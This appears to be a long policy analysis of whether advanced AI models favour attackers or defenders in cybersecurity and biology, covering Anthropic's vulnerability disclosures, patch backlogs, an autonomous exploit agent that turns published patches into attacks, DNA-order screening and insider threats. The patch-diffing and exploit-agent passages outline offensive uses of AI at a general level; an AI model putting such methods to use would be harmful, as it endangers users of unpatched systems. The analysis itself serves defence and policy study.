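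Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself. Anyone may read and reuse the code of these programs, which volunteers often maintain. They are unrelated to open-weight models. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds privately to the maintainers and keeps a public count. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed the figures for 22 May to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

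| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched ones tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic reported about 650. Anthropic's models had also flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, most of them still unchecked.

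In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so those fixes aren't counted. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked the company to slow down. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, so most of the wait comes from the backlog.

Time alone does not explain the shortfall. Even if all 629 patches counted in November fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of May's reports after more than five months. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the May total may have included duplicate reports, and Anthropic later removed many duplicates from its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

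A better excuse for maintainers is that many of the reports may be wrong or trivial. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without having an outside firm check them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. He received 45 reports and had examined 34. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws. Outside firms had judged 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be real, so Stenberg's experience may be unusual, or the unchecked reports may be much worse. The firms' figure also counts duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer has no reason to fix.

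Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has been the most persistent critic. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. If the partners' 10,000 serious flaws rest on similar ratings, the real number would be nearer 6,000, which is still very large. Garrity also found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed public ledger in November, compared with 629 in its headline count. The reason for such a large gap is unclear.

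Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, is also suspicious of the data, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The comparison with Opus 4.6 at Mozilla is evidence against him, though it comes from a partner and the two models searched different versions of the browser. He is right that outsiders can't check most of the findings. They are kept private partly because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

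### Running the example with the real rate of fixing

To allow for unfixed flaws, suppose defenders fix only a share $f$ of what they find. Their effective effort is then $fD$. If both sides search with effort 8 and defenders fix 6 per cent, as in May, defenders' effective effort is about 0.5. Attackers can then expect 7.6 usable flaws, compared with 1.6 under the original formula. At November's 12.4 per cent, they can expect 7.2. Using Garrity's count of fixes instead, the figure would be about 7.7.

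With equal effort, the number of usable flaws is now $E - fE^2/N$, which peaks at $E = N/(2f)$. If $f$ is below a half, that peak lies beyond $N$, the maximum effort for either side, so more searching by both sides always helps attackers. Even when $f$ is above a half, defenders start to gain only after effort passes the peak. In the example with ten flaws, raising both sides' effort from 2 to 10 makes defenders better off only if they fix more than 83 per cent of the flaws they find.

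Maintainers of open-source software have probably fixed fewer than half of the flaws reported to them, even on generous assumptions. If all 629 patches were for the 1,862 reports that outside firms had checked, and every unchecked report was worthless, maintainers would have fixed 34 per cent. Unannounced patches could raise this figure, but they would have to be very common to bring it above half.

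Companies that maintain their own code do far better, as Mozilla's 271 fixes suggest. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning a firm's own programs, used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in November 2026, up from about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). For firms like these, $f$ may be close to 1, and the original formula is a reasonable guide to what happens when both sides get better tools.

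The other assumptions matter less. Programmers introduce new flaws whenever they write new code, but some Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to check code before releasing it, which should reduce the number of new flaws. The independence assumption looks doubtful, because people running similar AI models on the same code are likely to find similar flaws. In 2005 the researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching achieves little, but AI tools may have changed this. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where an AI tool found a flaw and another researcher later found it separately.

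Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this kind of overlap favours defenders, because they find more of the flaws that attackers have. But it helps only if somebody fixes those flaws. Suppose both sides find the same eight flaws out of ten. Attackers are left with none if defenders fix all eight, but with about seven if defenders fix only 12.4 per cent. Overlap also makes delays in fixing flaws more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to find a reported flaw before it is fixed. OpenSSH's developers have responded by releasing fixes more often instead of saving them up.

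AI can also write the fixes. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Customers can get patches sooner this way, but a faulty patch can break the system it was meant to protect, so the operator of a power station might reasonably prefer to wait until testing is finished.

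### Fixes that show attackers where to look

A software fix protects users only after they install it. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* summarises a 2026 study of more than 22,000 breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch. They had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those already under attack, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. Some old equipment can no longer be fixed. SonicWall has told customers to stop using one generation of its firewalls at the edge of their networks and replace them immediately.

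Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare a program before and after an update, and the changed lines usually show where the flaw was. Security specialists call a flaw an n-day when the software's makers have fixed it but machines without the update are still vulnerable. Finding an n-day requires reading much less code than finding a zero-day, so the task is well suited to AI.

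Attackers have started to automate this work. In November 2026 Google's threat researchers described exploit_agent, a system they found on a server its operator had left exposed. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compares popular web programs before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an attack and launches it, with no human involved. The operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. GLM-5.3's success at turning Firefox fixes into attacks suggests that an open-weight model could do some of this work.

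Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out the help that patches give attackers, but it is easy to add. Take the case where attackers search with effort 2 and defenders with effort 8, and suppose defenders now fix everything they find and publish the fixes. If defenders had never searched, attackers could have used two flaws against everyone. The search reduces that number to 0.4 for a user who installs every update. For a user who installs none, it raises the number to 8.4, which is the two flaws attackers found themselves plus the eight that the fixes revealed, minus an overlap of 1.6.

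If a share $s$ of users does not update, the average number of usable flaws per user is

$A - \frac{AD}{N} + sD$

This is lower than $A$, the number without any defensive search, only if $s$ is less than $A/N$. Searching for flaws and publishing fixes therefore reduces average exposure only if the share of users who fail to update is smaller than the share of flaws that attackers would have found anyway. If attackers search at effort 2 out of 10, more than 80 per cent of users have to update, but at effort 8, just over 20 per cent is enough. So the case for finding and fixing everything becomes stronger as attackers' tools improve, and better open-weight models are one thing that improves them.

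The calculation is too pessimistic about patches because it assumes that attackers turn every published fix into an attack, when in fact they ignore almost all fixes. But developing each attack used to take days of skilled labour, and a system like exploit_agent removes most of that labour. The calculation should become more realistic over time unless people also start updating faster.

### Defenders whom no partner list reaches

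Project Glasswing had about 50 partners in May. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. On that estimate, the roughly 200 partners are at most one in a thousand of the defenders who would need them.

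The strongest case for broad access is that restricting it leaves out many defenders. These include most volunteer maintainers, whose code runs inside the products of companies that do have access, as well as hospitals and small utilities, which attackers can reach as easily as a large bank. Resilient Cyber's *the bottleneck was never finding the bugs* argues that restricted tools let well-funded teams pull ahead, while smaller organisations lack the staff to use open-weight models for defence.

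However, counting organisations makes the gap look bigger than it is, because fixing a flaw in one browser or operating system protects everyone who installs the update. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on a typical new partner's code could affect more than 100 million people. A few hundred well-chosen organisations may cover much of the software that matters for preventing an engineered catastrophe. They cover much less of the equipment that runs it, because each utility sets up its own network and makes its own mistakes.

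A small hospital would also gain little from a model that excels at finding zero-days. It can't repair the code in its scanners, and the scanners' makers may already have more bug reports than they can handle. It would gain more from a model that reads its logs, detects intruders and finds machines that need updates. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula doesn't cover this kind of defence, or most break-ins. In Verizon's data, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 per cent of breaches and by some other route, such as a stolen password, in the rest.

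Hugging Face is still the clearest example of safeguards obstructing a defender. It had to use open-weight models to investigate the July 2026 break-in. An investigator has to take apart the attacker's code and work out what each command did, so the requests look almost the same as those of someone building an attack. Running a model on its own machines also let the company keep its evidence private, which matters when logs may contain customers' passwords.

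Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse, rather than the newest one, and open-weight models several months behind the best were apparently good enough. Supporters of open weights can fairly say that nobody could have withdrawn those models from the company during the emergency, though approval from a closed developer before the attack might have served equally well. Hugging Face is unusually well placed to run an open-weight model at short notice, since hosting such models is its business. A water company under attack could hardly do the same, and would depend on having a contract with someone who could.

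Restriction also fails to keep out some attackers. Criminals sell stolen access to leading models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), according to Help Net Security. The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to several frontier models and some models running locally. Google's findings don't show how much the frontier models contributed, so they don't establish whether cutting off access to those models would have stopped the attacks or only made them less successful.

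### Attacks recorded in 2026

If better tools were already helping attackers much more than defenders, the record of real attacks should show it, but so far it shows only a moderate change. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws that attackers were first seen using in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4 per cent of the flaws published in the period, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools, or 1.3 per cent. AI-found flaws were therefore about as likely to be used in attacks as any others, which is some evidence that publishing them has not yet helped attackers much.

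The number of attacks can rise even as the percentage falls, because AI has greatly increased the number of published flaws. Attackers have also become faster. The average time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026 (CyberScoop, 2026). Some attacks come much sooner. In November, Hackaday reported that several groups were exploiting a new OpenSSH flaw about a week after the site first covered it, though the flaw affected only certain systems. The US government gave its agencies three days to install the fix.

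Google's figures cover two more months and look worse. Zero-day exploits reached 22 in August, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025, and published flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. One month is a small sample, and better detection may account for part of the rise. In the same month, attackers who used language models to test known flaws and list targets broke into the print-management software of hundreds of organisations, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*.

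States could exploit zero-days long before Mythos Preview existed, so AI does not explain every case. A group that Google suspects of spying for China used a zero-day in VMware's server-management software for more than two months before a fix appeared. A wider defensive search might have found the flaw first, which gives some support to broad access, though a restricted partner list can also include companies like VMware's owner, Broadcom.

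None of these attacks came close to an engineered catastrophe. They hit websites, print servers and company networks, and Google's researchers say the automated tools still sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch. An attack on a national grid would require patience and many steps. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that states still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations, while AI makes it easier for ordinary criminals to get started. If he is right, the first effect of wider access will be more crime, and the number of exploited flaws will be a poor measure of the risk of a catastrophe.

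### What specialists expect, and how much time defenders need

In a 2025 survey, Potter and colleagues asked AI and security researchers and practitioners whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The prevailing view was that it would continue to help attackers more, but that the gap would narrow over time. The survey predates Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, so it doesn't show how those changed people's views. The respondents' view resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern of early gains for attackers and later gains for defenders, but a shared intuition is only weak evidence for their formula. Anthropic, which sells tools to defenders, also expects a dangerous interim period followed by a lasting advantage for defenders.

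If the interim is the dangerous part, a restriction is useful to the extent that defenders can finish their repairs before open-weight models catch up. In cybersecurity, the measured lag is about four to seven months. Writing a patch for a serious flaw takes about two weeks, and a typical organisation takes another 43 days to install it, about two months in total. Companies that write and distribute their own fixes can therefore repair a great deal during the lag if they have enough engineers.

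Open-source maintainers are in a much worse position. They had 4,458 reports waiting in November and complete about 100 patches a month, so a delay of four to seven months gives them time for 400 to 700. Clearing the queue at that pace would take nearly four years, or more than a year if only a third of the reports describe real flaws, and no plausible restriction lasts that long. Broad access would not shorten the queue either if people used it mainly to send more reports. These projects need paid reviewers and tested patches, which Anthropic or any other developer could fund whether it chooses broad or restricted access.

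## Weighing what defenders gain in biology

Software makers can send one repair to every user, but to stop a new virus with a vaccine, scientists have to design and test it, factories have to make enough of it, and nurses have to inject people one at a time. In 2020, Britain and the United States began vaccinating the public about eleven months after the coronavirus's genetic sequence was published, which was unusually fast. Four decades of research have not yet produced a vaccine for HIV.

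An epidemic also grows while defenders work. If infections double every five days, they double twelve times in two months, which is about a 4,000-fold increase. A company that takes two months to install a software patch is at risk during that time, but the risk doesn't usually double every few days. A model that could design a vaccine in an afternoon would shorten only the first step, and testing, manufacturing and administering the vaccine would still take months.

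### Testing whether knowledge helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to judge whether publishing research makes misuse more or less likely. It followed the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed ideas from computer security without checking that those ideas applied.

Under this test, how much attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could understand and use it. The same factors apply to defenders, whose gain also depends on whether a good fix exists and how hard it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publishing is acceptable because someone else will do it soon. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That reasoning suits a rule for all developers better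 than a choice by one.

A case from 2013 shows how the test works in biology. Researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, and reported that no existing antitoxin worked against it. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), this also severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

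| Question | A flaw in Firefox | Botulinum toxin H |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers have found it anyway? | Often, by searching the code with AI tools | Probably, but with more difficulty |
| Could they use it? | Yes, and AI makes this cheaper | Only with considerable skill, since toxins are hard to turn into weapons |
| Would defenders learn anything useful? | Yes, Mozilla needs the details to write a fix | Yes, other laboratories could check the claim and test antitoxins |
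| Is there a fix? | Usually, within weeks | Yes, although nobody knew it at first |
| How does the fix spread? | Through an automatic update | One patient at a time |

The answers favour telling Mozilla about the Firefox flaw first and everyone else after most users have updated. They also favour giving the toxin's sequence to many more laboratories, but not necessarily to the public, since the samples that settled the question went from one laboratory to another. Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure may have been better, partly because the worst plausible outcome was a terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe.

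Lewis and colleagues are more critical of publishing an Australian experiment from 2001, in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. The worry was that someone might modify smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. Some experts thought publication had done good by prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues reply that the benefit of raising the alarm has to be much larger when the worst outcome threatens civilisation.

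Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. This reason hardly applies to models that find software flaws, but it does apply to biology, because people cannot easily stop breathing the same air as others.

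### Few skilled attackers or many unskilled ones

The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". They draw it as a curve, but simple arithmetic gives the same result. Let $a$ be the chance that someone could use a method once they had it, and $d$ the chance that they would have discovered it anyway. If the two are independent, publication raises their chance of being able to use the method by

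$a(1-d)$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a beginner has $a$ = 2 per cent and $d$ = 0, a trained biologist has 40 and 5 per cent, and a state laboratory has 95 and 90 per cent. Publication then adds 2 percentage points for the beginner, 38 for the biologist and 9.5 for the state laboratory. The state laboratory gains less than the biologist because it would probably have found the method without help.

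A good AI tutor would raise $a$. If it raised the beginner's $a$ to 20 per cent, every hazardous paper already published would become ten times as useful to beginners. No trial has found an effect this large, but the possibility is why releasing a model to the public can matter even if the model contains no secrets.

Lewis and colleagues draw a similar distinction between kinds of attacker. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, people can share easily discovered information widely, because these attackers probably have it already and defenders may not. Sharing even this information is risky when the likely attackers are many and unskilled, since many of them could not have found it themselves. They also argue that the most hazardous information is whatever solves the hardest remaining part of the problem or makes up for something attackers lack. A model that could watch a beginner's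 hands and correct mistakes would do both.

In biology, Righetti estimates that most of the risk added by public AI help would come from people without a biology PhD, so Lewis and colleagues' rule favours caution about public access to models that teach advanced virology. In cybersecurity, many skilled attackers are already well equipped, so defenders lose more when a developer withholds tools from everyone.

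Secrecy can also backfire, because late attempts to suppress a result draw attention to it. American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme. A developer that describes in detail which biological requests it finds most alarming runs a similar risk.

### RAND's nine layers

Since neither secrecy nor model safeguards will stop everyone, RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) proposes nine measures that would each make an attack harder or less attractive. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, one expands checks on people who buy biological materials that could be used in a weapon, two detect misuse of models and share warning signs, and three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing and rapid outbreak response. The plan is meant to address disasters at least ten times as bad as COVID-19, which killed a confirmed 7 million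 people.

If three independent layers of defence each stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in eight would get through. Real layers are not independent, because an attacker with enough money can get past several of them at once. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's answer, which is that obstacles may stop individuals with few resources but may not stop states, so a government has to persuade those states that an attack would fail or do them too much harm. This seems right, although the threat of being caught may not deter a doomsday cult.

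Several measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, and some will take years to build. Each good open-weight model also makes monitoring AI use less effective. But at least four of the nine measures (checks on materials, early warning, tracing and rapid response) work whatever model an attacker has. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, makes the same point about biological defences in general. Some of these defences also protect against laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks.

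### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories now order DNA rather than collect it from nature. They send a text file to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* calls this step the clearest point to intervene, because DNA is the only supply that reveals which virus someone means to make. Ordinary medical laboratories use the other supplies every day.

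Many DNA companies already check orders voluntarily. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI sent Congress a letter asking it to make these checks compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that some DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, which asks sellers to keep records for investigators. A Senate bill from January would require companies to check both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the federal rules currently cover only government-funded science.

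Even a good screening system would leave gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, which wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. Someone who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that let the order through. If a refusal by one supplier alerted the others, that chance would fall to 28 per cent, because the first order would have to succeed. This is a good argument for RAND's proposal to share warning signs. It also explains why Sentinel Bio wants to keep attackers unsure which suppliers are lax.

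Screeners also have to recognise dangerous orders, and most do so by comparing each order with a list of known dangers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms. From 13 October 2026, the US standard was due to require companies to screen sequences by function as well as by resemblance. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that eleven days before that date the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. Buyers can also get machines that make DNA in their own laboratories, so War on the Rocks suggests export controls on the machines if countries fail to set up their own checks.

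American rules may have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the US market. That incentive would do little to influence suppliers that sell only in their home countries.

### Detection, clean air and vaccines

Early detection lets defenders respond while an outbreak is still small. If infections double every five days, starting the response a month sooner means starting with 1/64 as many infections. But hospitals notice an outbreak only after patients fall ill. RAND has described a "silent" scenario in which a pathogen infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. Detecting it would require routinely testing people or their surroundings with methods that work without knowing the pathogen in advance. Batalis reports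 that US surveillance suffers from divided responsibilities and needs better technology.

In RAND's "fast" scenario, a lethal disease spreads too quickly for vaccines and drugs to keep up, so physical protection matters more. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) looks for preparedness measures of this kind. Respirators and air cleaners filter out particles regardless of which virus the particles carry, so an attacker would find it hard to design a virus that avoids both.

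Defenders in biology also have an advantage that software lacks, because they don't have to protect everyone. If each infected person infects $R$ others on average, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than this share of infections:

$1-\frac{1}{R}$

For $R = 3$, an outbreak shrinks once more than two-thirds of infections are prevented. Suppose cleaner air prevents 40 per cent of infections and respirators prevent 45 per cent of the rest. Neither is enough alone, but together they bring $R$ down to $3\times0.6\times0.55$, or 0.99, and the outbreak slowly dies out. Patching most computers, by contrast, doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one unpatched machine. But respirators have to be stockpiled before an emergency, and few people will pay for them in a year without one. RAND's third scenario, in which a pathogen persists in the environment, is harder still to defend against,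 because people would have to keep up their protection for a long time.

### Who needs a strong model

Most of these defences need money and organisation more than they need AI. The right-hand column of this table is a judgement, since nobody seems to have counted the users.

| Defence | Who has to act | Who needs a strong biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | DNA companies and lawmakers | The few teams that write screening software |
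| Early detection | Hospitals and public health laboratories | The few teams that analyse unusual samples |
| Respirators and clean air | Manufacturers, employers and the public | Almost nobody |
| Vaccines and treatments | Researchers, factories and health services | Many researchers, most of them at known institutions |
| Tracing an attack to its source | Forensic laboratories and governments | A few specialist laboratories |

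An ordinary clinic can use a public chatbot to summarise guidance or organise its supplies, but it gains nothing from a model that can redesign a virus. A small water company, by contrast, could use a strong hacking model to find security flaws in its own network.

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog summary of a RAND analysis, lists a single advantage that biological defenders now have over attackers, which is better access to tools, money and knowledge. It warns that cheaper and more widely available technology could erode this advantage. Giving everyone the same advanced model would speed up that erosion unless defenders benefited from it much more than attackers did.

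The best argument for wide access in biology is that it could help produce vaccines and treatments. Nobody knows in advance which laboratory will have the useful idea, and the toxin H mistake lasted as long as it did because too few people could check it. A list of approved users drawn mainly from large American and European institutions would leave out good laboratories elsewhere, some of them close to where the next outbreak begins. But these are much stronger reasons to approve many laboratories quickly than to give anonymous users the same capabilities.

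### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued for "defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technology faster and spreading it widely, so that attacks remain difficult even as dangerous capabilities improve. If everyone could get vaccines and treatments quickly, someone who made a dangerous virus would be much less likely to start a pandemic. OpenAI has adopted similar language for its Rosalind Biodefense programme.

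A post on the blog The Course Correct accepts much of this but argues that a technology has no single fixed balance between attack and defence. The post defines the balance as the attacker's cost compared with the defender's, which depends on who is fighting, what they want and where they are. A defensive tool can therefore help in one conflict and do harm in another.

The post imagines a country that builds impenetrable walls against its neighbours. One neighbour has contagious weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear. A vaccine could have the same effect, because a government that had secretly vaccinated its own people would have less reason to hold back a contagious weapon. The post concludes that peace depends more on alliances, investigation and other work by political institutions than on new inventions.

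This argument is convincing for states, and it fits RAND's view that states need deterring. It is weaker for the attackers who matter most in decisions about public access. The post concedes that in bioterrorism by a lone attacker, it makes sense to treat the good side as always the defender. The vaccine example also suggests a remedy Buterin would like, which is to share protection with other countries so that none can count on being the only one protected.

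Institutions also matter when the attacker acts alone, though for a different reason. After a breakthrough in vaccine design, governments would still have to decide whether DNA companies must screen orders, and somebody would have to pay for factories that stand idle between epidemics.

Defensive acceleration is also a poor argument for releasing a general biology model. People can share vaccines and air cleaners widely because these are hard to turn into weapons, but knowledge is more likely to help attackers as well as defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe note that an attacker can sometimes use the design of a detection system to avoid detection. Similarly, a model that helps users understand why a vaccine works may also help them understand how a virus could escape it.

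### Design tools and dangerous data

Limits on chatbots don't cover the programs biologists use for design. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that these biological design tools can predict a protein's shape, design new proteins and estimate a mutation's effects. War on the Rocks argues that they matter more than Claude or GPT for designing biological agents. Small teams can build them for a fraction of the cost of a frontier model, so slowing the large AI companies would do less for biosecurity than for cybersecurity.

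The tools are improving quickly. War on the Rocks reports that about one designed protein in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did by 2025, so a small team can now do work that once needed a large one. In September 2025 scientists reported using AI to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, an experiment Richard Moulange discussed with 80,000 Hours. Only about 5 per cent of the designs worked. The working ones were all at least 92 per cent identical to an existing virus, and skilled people still had to make them by hand. The result is a good reason to treat design tools as a separate risk, but it does not show that a beginner could use one to cause an epidemic.

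Developers of these tools can limit the risk in two ways. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends filtering the tools' inputs and outputs. Like chatbot filters, these work only when the developer hosts the tool. The developers of the virus-designing model instead removed data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. This safeguard also works on downloaded copies, at least until someone trains them on the missing data.

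That makes the data worth guarding. RAND's Steph Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that drug companies already keep much of their biological data private, and that she worries more about open tools and data from universities. She proposes levels of access that would reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. RAND points to human genome data as a precedent, because researchers already need approval to use some of it.

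Nobody can recall data that are already public, so the proposal would work best for new experiments. Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding how to handle a hazardous result before doing the work, which avoids a noisy argument over publication later. The proposal would slow science and leave fewer people to catch mistakes, as with toxin H. These drawbacks would be small if the rule covered only the few measurements most useful for making a virus more dangerous, but too large if it covered virology in general.

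The line between chatbots and design tools is also blurring. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in making drugs. According to Axios, the company does not offer this capability for general use in its most capable model. A developer can therefore stop its own model from running a design tool for the public, even when the tool is free to download. This would slow a skilled biologist somewhat, but it would be a much greater obstacle for someone who could not use the tool without help.

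### Different rules for biology and cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a developer has good reason to approve many defenders quickly and widen access within months, because many defenders have systems that only they can repair and similar open-weight models will arrive soon anyway. In biology, fewer people need the most dangerous capabilities, and a head start of a few months is too short to build vaccine factories or stockpile respirators. So it makes sense to give the public a model that explains ordinary biology, limit help with advanced virus research to researchers who apply, and widen access when better physical defences are in place rather than on a fixed date.

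This advice depends on restriction still keeping useful help from attackers, and RAND's tests of open-weight models cast doubt on that. If open-weight models turn out to help beginners as much as closed ones would, mandatory checks on DNA orders would do far more good than restricting closed models.

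## Counting the dangers inside trusted institutions

Reserving the strongest models for approved laboratories, agencies and companies keeps amateurs from using them, but leaves them available to the people best able to use them. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, such people are the more likely source of any attack that takes many steps. Secrecy can also weaken outside checks on these people. The term $T$ represents this danger in the earlier sum for the change in total risk. Nobody can reliably estimate its size, but there is a documented historical case of each way a trusted institution can fail.

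### A weapons programme disguised as medical research

The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons from the 1920s until 1992. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, its scientists developed agents that were more virulent, survived better in the environment, resisted treatment and were harder to diagnose. The most advanced work came after 1972, when the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. It then expanded the programme through Biopreparat, an organisation with tens of thousands of staff that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

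Biopreparat's institutes employed real microbiologists and did some real medical research, so they would have had good answers if an access programme had asked who they were and why they needed a biology model. Only an inspection of their work could have revealed that they were also developing weapons.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* lists eleven states that had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and 18 occasions between 1915 and 2000 when a state used or may have used such weapons. It puts the yearly chance of a state attack that kills thousands or tens of thousands of people at about 1 per cent. This is roughly seven times Righetti's estimate for epidemics started by lone attackers without AI, but the two figures use different thresholds, and the 1 per cent is closer to an assumption than a calculation.

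It also has little bearing on access policy, because a state that wants biological weapons can usually get AI without a developer's approval. The exception is when a government approves its own laboratories for access. If one of those laboratories ran a secret weapons programme, restriction would give the programme the best models and leave outsiders with weaker tools for detecting it.

### The anthrax letters

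In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence that spores in the letters shared rare variants with those in a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged that this evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but could not establish by itself where the spores came from. Other people could also get material from the flask. Investigators had spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before the government cleared him and paid him millions of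 dollars.

The dispute is mostly about who did it. The spores belonged to a strain that a limited number of laboratories held, so the attacker probably worked in one of them or got the material from somebody who did.

If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he had official approval, long experience and a legitimate reason for keeping anthrax. He also helped the FBI examine the letters. A panel that reviewed his psychiatric records later concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. Better vetting might therefore have kept him out, but the panel already knew that the FBI suspected him, and the same test would exclude many harmless people.

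A strong model could make an insider more dangerous by giving help that would otherwise have to come from colleagues. A colleague asked to help with a difficult step may wonder why the scientist needs it, while asking a model raises no such suspicion unless somebody reads the requests.

### The Sverdlovsk release

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and two years later a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

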